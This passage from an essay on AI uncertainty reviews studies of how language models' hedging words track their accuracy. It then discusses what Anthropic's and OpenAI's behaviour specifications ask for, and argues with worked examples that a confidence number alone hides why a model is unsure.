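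Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, found a similar pattern in older models such as GPT-4o. They compared each word with how often the answers containing it were correct, so their study measures calibration, not faithfulness. The average error was about 8 points within a set of questions and 18 points across sets, compared with about 17 points when the same models stated their confidence as a number. So words did better than numbers only on familiar kinds of question.

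A reader can still learn something from a model's hedging about whether its answer is right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numerical values that people assign to 115 expressions of uncertainty and used them to score answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. Duan and colleagues then learned a separate value for each expression from a model's own record of right and wrong answers. With these values, the hedging in a single answer predicted errors about as well as methods that sample many answers. The models' hedges therefore contain more information than a reader can get from the ordinary meanings of the words.

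Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that the hedging of five commercial models varied strongly with the subject and the conversation, with calibration errors of up to 44%. Some models' answers were less accurate when their wording signaled more confidence.

It helps to test for more than one thing, as one attempted fix shows. Earlier work had found that models' hedging seems more faithful to human readers when the prompt tells the models that they are good at sensing their own uncertainty. Liu and Cohan tried such a prompt on four models. In all four, the average confidence levels behind different words moved closer together, so a model's choice of word was a weaker sign of its confidence. An evaluator who relied only on the human meanings of the words would have missed this.

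### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, combines the three standards. It asks for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and asks Claude to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty. A trained habit of hedging may not be deliberate, but it still breaks the rule on confidence, because it conveys less confidence than the model has. It is hard to find out how much confidence a model "actually has", because repeated answers, stated numbers and hedging words can give different results.

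The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives more detailed instructions (OpenAI, 2025). As a rule of thumb, a model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. The document also lists sources of uncertainty, including gaps in the model's knowledge, unclear requests, and questions that nobody can answer definitively. These correspond to most of the explanations for the four 25% answers. A model could indicate the source with a phrase such as "If I understand what you mean" or "If my information is up to date".

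Under the October 2025 version, models were supposed to express doubt in ordinary language by default and give percentages or confidence intervals only when asked. That makes conversation more natural, but it relies on words that current models use inconsistently. An evaluator who wants numbers has to ask for them, and they may not match what the model would have told an ordinary user.

The same version ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When a model should hedge depends on how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one, which the ranking doesn't specify. Suppose the outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. Hedging is then never the best choice, because a confident answer has a higher expected score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and giving no answer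 does better below 50%. If a confident wrong answer loses 5 points instead of 2, hedging is best between 50% and 80%.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what a model is unsure of, and that OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

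### Whether users need one number

One objection is that people want a number they can use. A range of 0 to 100% is little help to someone who has to decide now. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which speakers tended to prefer expressing uncertainty in words, while listeners tended to prefer numbers. Numbers also make it easier to compare systems and hold them to account.

The objection is convincing when the user has to act immediately and can't learn anything more. If someone must bet on one of the four villages, a probability of 25% is enough to work out what the bet is worth, unless they want to avoid unknown odds as such.

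The case for reporting only a probability is less convincing when the user could look something up. Suppose naming the right option wins $100 and finding out more costs $10. For the villages, a guess is worth $25 on average, while consulting a guidebook guarantees the $100, leaving $90 after the cost. For the spinner, no book can help, so paying for one would waste $10. For the ambiguous cup, the user can explain which cup they meant at no cost. The system would report 25% in all three cases, so the user couldn't tell from the report whether to guess, consult a guidebook, or clarify the question.

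Ulmer and colleagues point out that exact numbers from a machine may suggest more precision than it has, and that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misinterpret them. A range reduces the false precision but is harder to act on. A system could instead give both a number and a reason, for example "about 25% each, but I know nothing about these villages and a guidebook would settle it". The user can then choose without first picking a decision rule for ranges.

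One objection to expressing uncertainty is that users prefer decisive answers and see constant hedging as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a system can flag only the particular date or line of code that it doubts. This would make hedging less intrusive, but it works only if the system can tell which date or line is doubtful.

The reason for the uncertainty also matters when the system can search for information. Yona and colleagues cite research showing that current search agents, which decide for themselves when to look something up, use their tools more than they need to. Such an agent should search for the oldest church, ask the user about the cup, and do neither for the spinner. Its programmers can't build that behaviour on the confidence score alone, because the score is 25% in all three cases.
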